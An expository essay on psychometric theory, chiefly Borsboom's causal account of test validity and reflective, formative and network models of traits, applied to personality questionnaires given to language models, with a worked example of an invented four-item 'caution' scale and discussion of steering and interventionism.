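# Latent traits and the causal theory of test validity, applied to language models

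## Three ways a trait can be related to test answers

Psychologists measure personality mostly by questionnaire. A person reads short statements, such as "I worry about things", and marks on a scale how well each one fits. Adding up the marks for all the statements about one characteristic gives a score for it. Psychologists call these lasting characteristics traits, and the best-known set is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychometrics is the discipline that builds and checks such tests.

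In the last few years, researchers have begun giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 18 of them. Users want to know how a given model will behave, safety researchers want to know how it handles risk, and some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Scores are easy to obtain but harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how the trait relates to the answers. The trait may be a hidden cause of the answers, or it may only summarize them. The answers may also be correlated because they influence one another, without any underlying trait.

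### How a language model takes a questionnaire

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay the same in every conversation once training is finished. The context differs between conversations. It is all the text the model receives before it answers, including earlier turns and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. The computer runs this text through the weights in a long series of steps, and the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, change with the context. The last step produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

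An item is one question or statement in a test, with its response scale. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical form. The prompt gives the language model a statement about itself, for instance that it loves to daydream, and asks which of five options fits best, from "Very Accurate" (scored 5) to "Very Inaccurate" (scored 1). The trait score is the average over all the items for that trait. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. For example, liking poetry counts towards openness, so answering "Very Accurate" to "Do not like poetry" scores 1.

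The researcher also has to decide what else the context contains. Many studies start a new conversation for every item. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to each model 30 times and used the mean as the item's score. Other researchers go through the questionnaire as a person would. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave each language model one standard instruction and then the items one after another, in their original order.

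When a whole questionnaire is given in one conversation, the earlier questions and answers stay in the context and affect later answers. Sandhan and colleagues showed this by replacing each earlier answer with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the language models had chosen only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to C completely. All four models are old, and the size of the effect may well differ in newer ones. A shared conversation also made answers more consistent. When the researchers shuffled the order of the response options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer under all three orderings on 45% of items asked in isolation and on 91% of items asked in a shared conversation.

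A researcher can have the language model write its answer or look at the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers. Serapio-García and colleagues took the response option that was most probable as a continuation of the prompt. A variant averages all the options, weighted by their probabilities, so if "4" has probability 0.7 and "5" has 0.3, the score is 4.3. For the seven models in Contreras's set that expose these probabilities, the weighted score and the mean of 30 written answers correlated at .999 on average, so the choice between them hardly matters with fresh conversations and repeated sampling.

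The layout of the item is a more serious worry. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents every item from the established questionnaires in two versions, one with the options listed from high to low and the other from low to high. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) varies the order of the options together with two other choices, whether the conversation is fresh or running and whether the answer is written or taken from token probabilities.

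### Three pictures

Suppose someone wants to know how cautious various language models are, and writes four items, each with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Warn: "I add warnings to advice that could lead to harm."
- Decline: "I turn down requests whose purpose is unclear."
- Unsure: "I point out when I am not certain of a fact."
- Ask: "I check with the user before a step that cannot be undone."

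The items are invented, but they resemble those in real instruments. Suppose language models that score high on one item tend to score high on the others.

On the reflective account, caution causes the four answers, as the temperature of a room causes the readings of four thermometers on its walls. The readings rise and fall together because they all depend on the temperature, which would exist without the thermometers. A diagram of this account has arrows from the trait to each item. The trait is then a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from several observed answers.

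The formative account reverses the arrows, so they run from the items to the score. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which the short note *Formative and Reflective Models* illustrates with education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, rather than resulting from it. On this account, caution is the result of combining the four answers.

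In a network account, the items influence one another directly, and no separate variable represents the trait. Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues (2013) compare the three accounts in *Deconstructing the construct* and argue for this one, using depression as their example. Lack of sleep leads to fatigue, fatigue leads to further symptoms, and "depression" is the name for the whole network of symptoms. Caution in a language model might work similarly, with admitting uncertainty making the model more likely to add a warning, and adding a warning making it more likely to check before it acts.

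### The reflective equation

Of the three, the reflective account makes the most exact claim, and nearly all the statistics in the literature on personality tests presuppose it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against the use of human tests on AI systems, write it as one line per item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer of a respondent whose trait value is zero, which is conveniently set at the average. Intercepts differ between items because some statements are easier to agree with than others. The loading is how much the expected answer changes when the trait increases by one unit. If Warn has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.8, a language model one unit above average in caution has an expected answer of 4.3, and one two units below average has an expected answer of 1.9. The error is everything else that affects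 the answer, such as an odd word in the item or randomness in token sampling.

Formally this is an ordinary regression, except that nobody has data on the predictor. The equation for a single item is therefore untestable, since any answer fits some combination of trait and error. But as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the equations for several items taken together do have testable consequences, because the same unseen trait appears in all of them.

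The equations constrain the data through an assumption called local independence, under which the items are statistically independent once the latent variable is held constant. Among language models with exactly the same degree of caution, knowing a model's answer to Warn doesn't help predict its answer to Decline. Across all the models it does help, but only because of the trait: a high answer to Warn suggests a cautious model, and cautious models tend to answer high on Decline too.

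Local independence can fail for ordinary reasons. Two items with nearly the same wording will share quirks that have nothing to do with caution. If a language model is given Warn and Decline in the same conversation, its answer to Warn is part of the context for Decline, so one answer can affect the other directly rather than through a trait. Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents this, and any remaining dependence between the answers must then come from the weights or from text that the prompts have in common.

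### Four items on caution

A correlation needs a set of respondents that differ from one another. In human testing these are people, but there is no settled equivalent for language models. Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 language models as one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues worked within each model and created variation by prompting. They combined 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with different phrasings around the item, and reused the resulting 1,250 combinations from test to test. Repeating the questionnaire is not enough. If the prompt is fixed and every item has its own conversation, the answers to Warn and Decline on any one repetition are independent draws, so their correlation approaches zero over many repetitions, however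 cautious the model is. Below, the respondents are a large number of different language models, each with one score per item.

Now let the reflective equation be true of the four items, with loadings of 0.8 for Warn, 0.7 for Decline, 0.6 for Unsure and 0.5 for Ask. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure the trait and all the answers in standard deviations from their averages. The intercepts then drop out, and a covariance between two answers is the same thing as a correlation. Multiply the equations for Warn and Decline and average over all the models. One term is 0.8 × 0.7 times the variance of the trait, which is 1. Every other term contains an error, and these average to zero, because the errors are unrelated to the trait and, by local independence, to each other. The correlation between two items is therefore the product of their loadings:

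| | Decline (0.7) | Unsure (0.6) | Ask (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Decline (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Unsure (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs. For each of them, multiply the two correlations:

- Warn–Decline and Unsure–Ask: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Warn–Unsure and Decline–Ask: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- Warn–Ask and Decline–Unsure: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

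The three products are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.168 in any order. Other loadings would give a different number, but the three products would still match, so checking whether they match is a way to test for a single common cause. Psychometricians call this condition vanishing tetrads (a tetrad is the difference between two of the products). *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics*, an online textbook chapter, gives it as an example of a constraint that some reflective models place on data.

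Testing whether one common cause explains the correlations takes at least four items. With three items there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so one can nearly always solve for the loadings exactly (Warn's is the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is 0.8), and nothing is left over to check. Four items give six correlations for four loadings, so a single common cause can fail to fit. Suppose Warn and Decline had almost the same wording, so that their correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.70 with the rest unchanged. The first product would become 0.21 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and one common cause would no longer account for the table.

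Products calculated from real data rarely match exactly, so a researcher has to judge whether they differ by more than chance would produce. That is hard to tell with few respondents. In a study of 25 language models, such as Contreras's, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.78, which is too wide to distinguish it from a correlation of 0.70.

Equal products suggest that the answers have one common cause, but they don't show that the cause is caution. Agreement means more caution in all four items, so a habit of choosing the high end of the scale would pass the test just as well. Meyer and colleagues add a separate term for such a habit to their version of the equation. They can estimate it only because some of their items are reverse-keyed, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions while the habit pushes both the same way.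 Some networks can also produce equal products without a common cause. A formative score doesn't constrain the products, because the parts of a composite need not correlate.

### The same score under each account

Suppose a language model answers 5, 3, 5 and 4 on the four items, for an average of 4.25. Its developer then trains it to answer 5 on Decline and changes nothing else, which raises the average to 4.75. Has the model become more cautious?

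On the reflective account, the model's caution has not changed. The developer has altered the score without altering the trait, like someone moving a thermometer's needle by hand, so the new score is a worse measurement. A real rise of one standard deviation in caution would raise all four answers, by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. The items are also replaceable on this account, because another statement that reflects the same trait could stand in for Ask and the score would estimate the same quantity. The account also gives some reason to expect cautious behaviour in a situation none of the items mentions, provided the trait causes behaviour there as well. People usually want to draw this conclusion from a personality score. On the causal theory of validity, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and its variation produces the variation in the scores.

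On the formative view, caution did increase, because it is defined as the average of the four answers and that average went up. Dropping Ask would therefore change what "caution" means, and a score of 4.75 is no basis for predicting the answer to a fifth item. Some familiar quality checks also no longer apply. High agreement among items counts in favour of a reflective test, but the parts of a good composite may have little to do with one another. Bollen and Diamantopoulos, who defend formative indicators, warn that these indicators have serious implications for factor analysis and reliability theory.

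In a network, the effect of training on one item depends on the links between items. If Decline influences Warn and Ask, training on Decline alone will shift those two. A developer who wanted a more cautious model would then look for the item with the strongest outgoing links, but under the reflective account that search would be a waste of effort.

Brauer, Day and Graham, in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, complain that social scientists rarely ask which of these relations they mean, even while certifying their measures as reliable and predictive. They add that a construct may be only a label for things that happen to correlate. A statistical model that fits well doesn't show which relation holds. *Formative and Reflective Models* makes this point about the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests. The Rasch model deals only in associations, and a trait that causes its indicators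 can produce the same associations as indicators that make up a composite. The developer's experiment does distinguish the accounts, because it changes one answer and checks whether the others change. Psychologists can rarely run such a clean experiment on a person, but Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene directly on a language model and observe the effect on the same model.

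## The argument that a valid test needs a trait that causes the answers

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, argued that a researcher who fits a reflective model and calls the score an estimate has already chosen among the three accounts, even if the researcher means only to report scores. In 2003 they defended realism about latent variables, the view that the latent variable in a fitted model refers to something that exists independently of the test. Their 2004 paper, *The Concept of Validity*, bases its definition of validity on the same view.

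### Why an estimate needs something to estimate

Psychologists use "latent variable" for two different things. One is the trait term in the reflective equation, which is a piece of mathematics. The other is the number they calculate from the answers, usually a weighted sum, and nothing about that number is hidden. They connect the two by calling the sum an estimate of the trait. The 2003 argument turns on that word:

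- An estimate can be wrong.
- It can be wrong only if there is a true value for it to miss.
- Neither the sum itself nor a convenient fiction supplies such a value.
- So whoever calls the score an estimate assumes a trait that exists independently of the test.

The claim about sums and fictions needs the most defense, because many psychologists would say that a trait is either a sum or a fiction.

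Operationalists hold that a trait is nothing more than the score on a particular test, which implies that every set of items has its own trait. Warn and Decline would define one kind of caution, Unsure and Ask another, and nobody could state the hypothesis that all four measure the same thing. The reflective model exists to test that hypothesis. Adaptive testing, which gives people different questions but scores them on a common scale, would make no sense either. The argument seems right on this point.

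Constructivists are harder to answer. They regard the trait as a useful fiction for organising observations, so they can ask only that a model fit the answers, without calling it true. Borsboom and colleagues reply with two models that always fit the data equally well, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated latent variables. If "true" means only "fits", then assuming either model amounts to assuming the other, and a researcher would be estimating the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. This is awkward, but Borsboom and colleagues admit that a constructivist who never believed in any of the latent variables can accept it. They claim only that realism is the natural reading of what researchers do, and they leave it to constructivists to work out another.

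The argument also gives no reason to believe in any particular trait. If people toss coins and a researcher records each toss as an answer to a test item, the results fit the Rasch model perfectly, although the "test" measures nothing. A good fit also does not show what kind of thing the trait is. The correlations that lead psychologists to five personality dimensions, on which people differ by degree, are equally consistent with people coming in six distinct types. The 2003 paper establishes only that if the score is an estimate of caution, then caution exists.

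### Two conditions for validity

Under the 2004 definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test outcomes. Borsboom gives the reasoning in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Nobody can measure something that does not exist, and if the attribute exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all.

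The causal theory went against most of the literature, though it may sound obvious. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl had tied the meaning of a construct to its nomological network, the set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and observations. Later theorists, notably Messick and Kane, treated validity as a judgment about how well evidence supports an interpretation of the scores. On the causal theory, a term such as "caution" has to refer to something in the respondents, and its relations with other terms are not enough to make a test valid. Correlations are also insufficient. Scores on the caution test could correlate with how often language models decline harmful requests because both depend on how much safety training the developer did, without any general caution that produces the answers.

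Borsboom also separates validity from validation. Validity is a property that a test has or lacks, whether or not anyone knows it, and validation is the research people do to find out. He compares validity to truth and validation to the testing of theories. He thinks theorists have described the research so thoroughly that they have overlooked the property.

On this definition, validity does not come in degrees, since the attribute either affects the scores or it doesn't. An unreliable test can be valid, and so can a test with biased items. Borsboom accepts these surprising consequences and leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical side of psychometrics. But they make the definition very permissive. If a habit of choosing the high end of the scale also influences the four caution answers, then the same test is valid for both caution and that habit. A user learns little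 from knowing that a test is valid in this sense without also knowing how much of the variation in scores comes from the trait.

Borsboom and colleagues' practical advice is more demanding than their definition. They want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects test scores, instead of the attribute's relations with other attributes. This is hard to do for personality questionnaires. Borsboom remarks in his dissertation that psychologists generally have no idea what happens between a person reading a personality item and answering it.

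### Differences between persons and causes within a person

The causal condition is about variation, and the variation in ordinary test data comes from many people who each take the test once. Borsboom and colleagues think a causal claim about differences between these people is defensible, because people who differ in the trait give different answers on average, the difference in the trait comes before the difference in the answers, and without it the answers would not differ. But they acknowledge that psychologists can seldom identify the trait except through the answers it is supposed to explain.

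They reject the step from there to a claim about a single person. Their example is Einstein taking an intelligence test. The data compare him with other people, so saying that he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent can only mean that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower. They also imagine him working on one item, finding the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the series, tries out some rules, recognises the Fibonacci numbers, adds 5 and 8, and writes 13. Perception, memory and insight all contribute to the answer. General intelligence is a variable for describing how people differ, and is not a further step in this process.

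Simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, which the 2003 paper describes, show that a pattern found across many people need not hold within most of them. The simulated people had different structures, so that one person's answers depended on a single latent variable, another's on two, and so on. A simple model with one or two latent variables still fitted the group's data excellently at any given moment, even when most individuals had some other structure. Studies of real people's personality ratings over time have also found structures that differ from the one between people.

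Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort constructs by how variation between people relates to variation within a person. For a locally homogeneous construct, people differ from one another on the same dimension along which each person changes, as may be true of mood or arousal. For a locally heterogeneous construct, the structure within individuals differs from the structure between them. A locally irrelevant construct doesn't vary within a person. It produces differences between people but, on their view, explains nothing about any one of them. They think Big Five traits would be of this kind if people have them for life.

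Part of their case is that a trait is constant within a person, and a constant cannot be a cause. This is doubtful as a general principle. The thickness of a wall is constant, but it still explains why the neighbours can't hear the piano, because they would hear it if a builder made the wall thinner. The 2003 paper in effect grants this for height. Einstein could have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller, and putting him in platform shoes would show it. Psychologists have no comparable way to test the effect of intelligence within a person, and more data from other people would not supply the missing evidence.

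In his dissertation, Borsboom is not much troubled by this gap. He points out that variation in smoking causes variation in cancer across a population, although smoking doesn't cause cancer in every smoker. In the same way, variation in a trait could cause variation in scores without the trait operating in each individual. But this makes the existence condition weaker than it first looked. The 2003 paper describes traits that cannot be found in individuals as emergent properties of the population, which different processes in different people may bring about. Such a trait may well exist, but it is not the hidden quantity inside the respondent that most users of personality tests have in mind.

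### Doing without the trait

Several objections come from people who accept the statistics but not the metaphysics. The philosopher Brian Hood argued in 2013 that a reflective model requires no firm ontological commitment. In one sense this is clearly true. A researcher can suppose that the four caution items have a common cause, check whether the three products of correlations match, and abandon the idea if they don't, without ever believing that the cause exists. The 2003 argument allows such suppositions, but it rules out saying that the score measures caution while denying that there is any caution to measure. The two sides disagree about whether a researcher can suspend judgment about the trait's existence. That seems fine while the researcher is trying out a reflective model, but it is no longer an option once they report that one language model is more cautious than another.

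Peterson defends what he calls methodological empiricism, on which researchers can choose between measurement models on empirical grounds without taking a stand on whether the latent variable exists. The usual objection is that data can't settle the choice because different models can fit the same correlations, but this works only against an empiricist who looks at nothing but correlations. The developer's experiment of retraining Decline and checking the other three items is also empirical, and it can distinguish the reflective account from the network account. The more such experiments researchers can run, the less they have to settle by philosophical argument. The empiricist still faces a difficulty, because reasons for expecting a certain result from an experiment nobody has yet run will usually mention a cause.

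A more radical proposal is to give up on measurement and ask only whether the scores predict something useful. Borsboom and colleagues call this instrumentalism. They object that it doesn't explain why the predictions succeed and gives no reason to weight the items by their loadings. The second objection need not trouble an instrumentalist, since someone who only wants to predict which language models delete files without asking should choose the weights that predict deletion best. The first is more serious. Suppose caution scores predict deletions among today's models only because a few developers train their models both to give cautious answers and to ask before deleting files. A new developer who trained only for good answers on the questionnaire would break the connection, and we could not have foreseen this from the earlier success of the predictions.

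The last worry concerns traits that merely summarise behaviour. If "cautious" is short for "adds warnings, declines unclear requests, admits uncertainty and checks before acting", then a language model's caution can't explain why it adds warnings, because adding warnings is part of what "cautious" means. Borsboom agrees in the dissertation that nobody can claim that A causes B while also holding that A is constructed out of B. So this is more a consequence of the causal theory than an objection to it. On that theory, a questionnaire whose trait is a summary doesn't measure anything, even if the summary is useful.

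A defender of the trait can reply that the summary is evidence of a lasting state that existed before the answers and produced them. In people that state would presumably be in the brain, and in a language model it would have to be in the weights or activations. The trait could then again be a cause of the answers, but its defender would have to show that there is one such state and not four separate habits.

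### The charge of an ontological error

Sühr and colleagues apply the 2004 definition to language models in a position paper first released in July 2025 and revised in May 2026. They give the example of a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that it had died. In their view, people make this kind of mistake, which they call an ontological error, when they take a language model's score on a human personality test as strong evidence of a human trait.

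Sühr and colleagues see two ways that transferring a human psychological test to language models can fail. First, the loadings come from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and may be different for language models. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the latent variable in the same way in two groups. Second, the theory behind the test may not transfer, because psychologists developed it to describe how people think, feel and behave, and language models may differ from one another in quite different ways than people do. Sühr and colleagues would like researchers to find out how models differ first and then write tests for those differences.

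A finding of "no significant difference from humans" on a personality test is weak evidence that a language model has a personality, because a program could get similar scores without one. In one reference sample, average human scores on the Big Five lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Since many items are reverse-keyed, a program that gave the same answer to every item would also score near the middle.

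The label "ontological" is stronger than these arguments justify. Sühr and colleagues define the error as treating the scores as measurements of the human trait without first re-establishing that the test works for the new respondents. In Borsboom's terms, this is a failure of validation. A researcher who skips that step hasn't justified the conclusion, but it could still be true, and Sühr and colleagues say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. The robot case is different because everyone knows how a robot arm works and that it contains no heart, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what produces a language model's answers to a questionnaire.

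They don't expect the existence condition to be easy to meet. Their example is working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 as distinct from short-term memory. Psychologists needed about 25 years of experiments to show that the two are connected but separate.

### Who the persons are

Everything in the 2003 argument about persons depends on what counts as one. For language models researchers have given at least three answers, often without comment:

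| Respondents | What differs between them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many language models | Weights | Meyer and colleagues, 56 models |
| One language model under many prompts | Context | Serapio-García and colleagues, 1,250 prompt combinations |
| One language model, same questionnaire repeated | Chance, and the earlier answers it leaves in the context | Sühr and colleagues, 100 runs of GPT-4 |

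A latent variable fitted to any of these explains only the kind of difference in its own row. If caution accounts for the pattern across 56 models, it is a source of differences between sets of weights, whereas if it accounts for the pattern across prompts, it is a source of differences between contexts for a single set of weights. The two may not be the same, just as the simulated people differed from their group.

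The worked example in the position paper has this problem. Sühr and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times at temperature 1, keeping earlier answers in the context. The item about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variance in answers to the item that open-mindedness explains, which is about 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't be used to measure the personality of language models.

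But the human figure comes from differences between people, and the model's figure comes from differences between runs of a single model. If a psychologist could test one person 100 times in a row, the loadings might not match those of the 470 either. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them identically every time, as one would expect from a respondent with a stable trait. Another problem is that they estimated the loadings by principal component analysis, whose components are weighted sums of the answers, not hidden causes of them. So the example shows that the human pattern doesn't describe how one old model varies from run to run, but not whether it describes how models differ from one another. Sühr and colleagues also mention that they found no invariance when they created variation by assigning personas or by fixing the first answer at random,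 but these are again variations within one model.

### What this means for a claim about one model

Suppose the four caution items fit a reflective model across a large set of language models, and one language model, A, scores well above the rest. On the causal theory, a researcher with good evidence for both conditions may say that A scores higher than the others because it is more cautious. It doesn't follow that A added a warning to a particular piece of advice because of its caution, or that making A more cautious would raise all four of its answers. Those are claims about what happens inside A, and comparing A with other models provides no evidence about that.

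Psychologists usually have to stop here, partly for a practical reason. To know how likely one person is to give a certain answer, they would need many independent replications with that person, but the person remembers earlier attempts. The theorists Lord and Novick imagined brainwashing the person between attempts. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that nobody can test whether the model for the group also holds for the individual. With a language model, a researcher can easily remove the memory of earlier attempts by opening a new conversation. By repeating the question in new conversations, the researcher can estimate the probability that model A agrees with Warn under a given prompt. The researcher can then vary the prompt, work out the loadings within A, and compare them with the loadings across models. If they match, there is some support for treating caution as locally homogeneous.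 If they don't, the group's caution score is a poor guide to how A behaves from one conversation to the next.

Direct interventions on a model's parameters, training data or context do what platform shoes do for height, and psychologists have no equivalent for intelligence. They also remove the difficulty about constants, because researchers can change the weights. Even so, Sühr and colleagues warn that showing a trait to be the cause may take many experiments. An intervention on A is evidence of a caution trait operating inside A only if the four answers move in roughly the same proportions as the loadings across models, with Warn moving about 1.6 times as far as Ask.

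## What a trait would have to be to act as a cause inside a neural network

In the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 theory of causation, interventionism, X causes Y, roughly, if changing X would change Y while everything else that bears on Y stays the same. A language model's caution would therefore be a cause of its answers if changing its caution in this way would change them. The theory assumes little about what causes are. As the philosopher Markus Eronen (2024) points out in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, it requires only a coherent idea of how someone could change the supposed cause. Even this is hard to provide for caution, because a developer can change the system prompt, the weights or the activations, but it isn't obvious which of these changes, if any, would be a change in caution.

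### Changing one thing and nothing else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the theory with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, which shows that the reading doesn't cause storms. The experiment can still mislead if the experimenter pushes the needle down only on days when the air pressure is low, because low readings would still go with storms. The experimenter therefore has to choose the days independently of the weather.

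Random assignment is not enough either. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to randomly chosen patients, and they recover faster than the others only because they expect it to help. Giving them the drug sped up their recovery, but the drug itself did nothing. An intervention on X shows that X causes Y only if it affects Y solely through X. Philosophers call such an intervention surgical.

A system prompt can fail in the same way as the pill. If the operator writes "Warn users about risks and check before you delete anything", the answers to Warn and Ask will probably rise. The instruction nearly dictates those answers, so the rise is no evidence that a caution trait produces them. "You are a careful assistant" is better because it mentions none of the four items. But a model could still work out how a careful assistant would answer each one without acting any more carefully.

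A causal claim can be true even if nobody can carry out the change. The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. The theory is circular in one respect, because changing X already means causing something, so it can't explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. Researchers can still use it to work out what evidence a causal claim needs.

### Why psychologists can rarely do this to a trait

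Psychologists can control what people see, hear or swallow, but they can change thoughts and feelings only indirectly, through things such as instructions and tasks. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, call these interventions fat-handed because they change several mental states when the experimenter wanted to change one. For example, nobody knows how to make people feel less in control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety, so if they then do worse at a task, any of these changes may be the reason.

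The main example is ego depletion, the claim that self-control uses up a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people who first resist a plate of cookies do worse on a difficult puzzle than people who had nothing to resist. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the claim before a replication across many laboratories found an effect close to zero. Even a real effect would not show that a resource had run out, because resisting cookies may also annoy people or lower their motivation. Experimenters can't easily check which of these they changed, because they have only self-reports and indirect signs.

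Eronen made the general argument in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020). He adds that psychological interventions are usually "soft", meaning they push a variable up or down without fixing its value. A lasting trait such as neuroticism is presumably even harder to change on its own than a passing feeling.

With a language model, a researcher can set any weight or activation to any value, leave the other settings alone, and undo the change afterwards. Such a change is numerically precise, but it may still be fat-handed with respect to the trait, meaning that it alters other properties too. For example, a researcher might take the average difference between the activations on cautious texts and on careless texts, and add it while the model answers the questionnaire. If the cautious texts were also longer and more formal, the change would also add length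 and formality. Unlike a psychologist, the researcher can look for such side effects by giving the altered model hundreds of other tests, each in a fresh conversation.

### Four candidates for the trait

The trait might be a difference between the weights of two models. Weights are the same in every conversation, so this could explain why model A scores higher on caution than model B whenever both get the same prompt, but not why A is more cautious in one conversation than in another. Two models from different developers differ in billions of weights, and together these differences account for everything that distinguishes the models, including how well they speak French or do arithmetic. Someone who locates caution in the weights therefore has to say which part of the difference is the caution. This is most feasible when one model is a further-trained copy of the other, because a researcher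 can subtract one set of weights from the other and add back only part of the result. When the models have different designs, their weights don't correspond one to one, so this subtraction isn't possible.

While a model processes a token, its activations at any one stage form a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the position of the activations along the direction. If the activations were only (2, −1, 3) and the direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the position would be 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. Adding the direction once gives (2.6, −1, 3.8), whose position is 4.6. A sparse feature is a direction that researchers find by training a second network to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time.

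If a direction in a model's activations represented caution, it could explain why the four answers rise and fall together across contexts, since the position along it would affect all of them. It could explain a difference between two models only if both had such a direction and one model's activations usually lay further along it. But the entries in two models' lists of activations don't correspond, so a researcher would need some way to decide whether a direction in one represents the same trait as a direction in the other. A position along the direction may also predict cautious answers only because it reflects something else that causes them, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Researchers can test this by changing the position and checking whether the answers change.

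Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that research on the insides of language models can yet support claims about broad attributes. He points out that researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He is writing about capabilities such as reasoning, but the doubt also applies to traits such as caution. Steering experiments on personality traits are an attempt to address it.

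The trait might instead be a state that the context sets up. When the system prompt describes a careful assistant, the model computes activations from that description that can affect every later token in the conversation. Such a state could explain why a model keeps up a character over many turns, and why the same weights give different scores under different prompts. It ends with the conversation, so by itself it can't explain a difference between two models that both start from an empty context. The nearest human comparison would be a mood or a role. When the questions are all asked in one conversation, agreement among the answers is weak evidence of such a state, because earlier answers affect later ones.

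Weights, directions and states can also be parts of one explanation. Training might give model A weights that produce the same cautious state at the start of every conversation, and that state might be a position along some direction. The weights would then explain why model A differs from model B, and the state would explain why model A's answers are consistent.

Caution may also have no single mechanism behind it. One mechanism might respond to dangerous substances, another might add hedging phrases, and others might react to words like "delete". The cautious answers would then come from many small contributions, none of which amounts to caution. That would explain why the answers agree only loosely and why disabling any one component makes little difference. Citing the combined pattern of these contributions as the cause explains nothing if the pattern is defined only as whatever produces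 the cautious answers. Anyone who proposes a pattern as a cause needs a rule for measuring the amount of caution from the activations before the model answers, and a way to raise that amount.

Eronen's example of impaired concentration, a common psychiatric symptom, shows how such a proposal can go wrong. Patients use the phrase for mental blanks, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, and each produces the answers to different items, no single state of impaired concentration produces the answers. The questionnaire would fail even Eronen's minimal condition, that the attribute has some causal effect on the test outcome. A language model's caution could likewise be several different states. Warn might depend on how likely harm is, Unsure on how well the training data covered a fact, and Ask on a rule about deleting files.

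### Whether a pattern can be a cause

The weights and activations determine the probability of every token a model writes, so a pattern such as caution seems to have nothing left to cause. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises the same worry about minds and brains. Kim directed it against the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva, 2020) explains that the argument is meant to show that anyone who holds this view must accept that mental properties, and large-scale properties in general, cause nothing.

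Woodward replies that an experiment can change a higher-level variable and the lower-level variables that make it up at the same time. On this view, testing whether caution affects a model's answers doesn't require holding every activation fixed, which would be impossible because a pattern can't change while all the numbers that make it up stay the same. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that the usual exclusion arguments go wrong by imposing this requirement. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he rejects it because it would make every higher-level variable inert. The example of temperature supports his view, since nobody can warm a room without speeding up its molecules, yet few people would conclude that temperature has no effect on thermometers.

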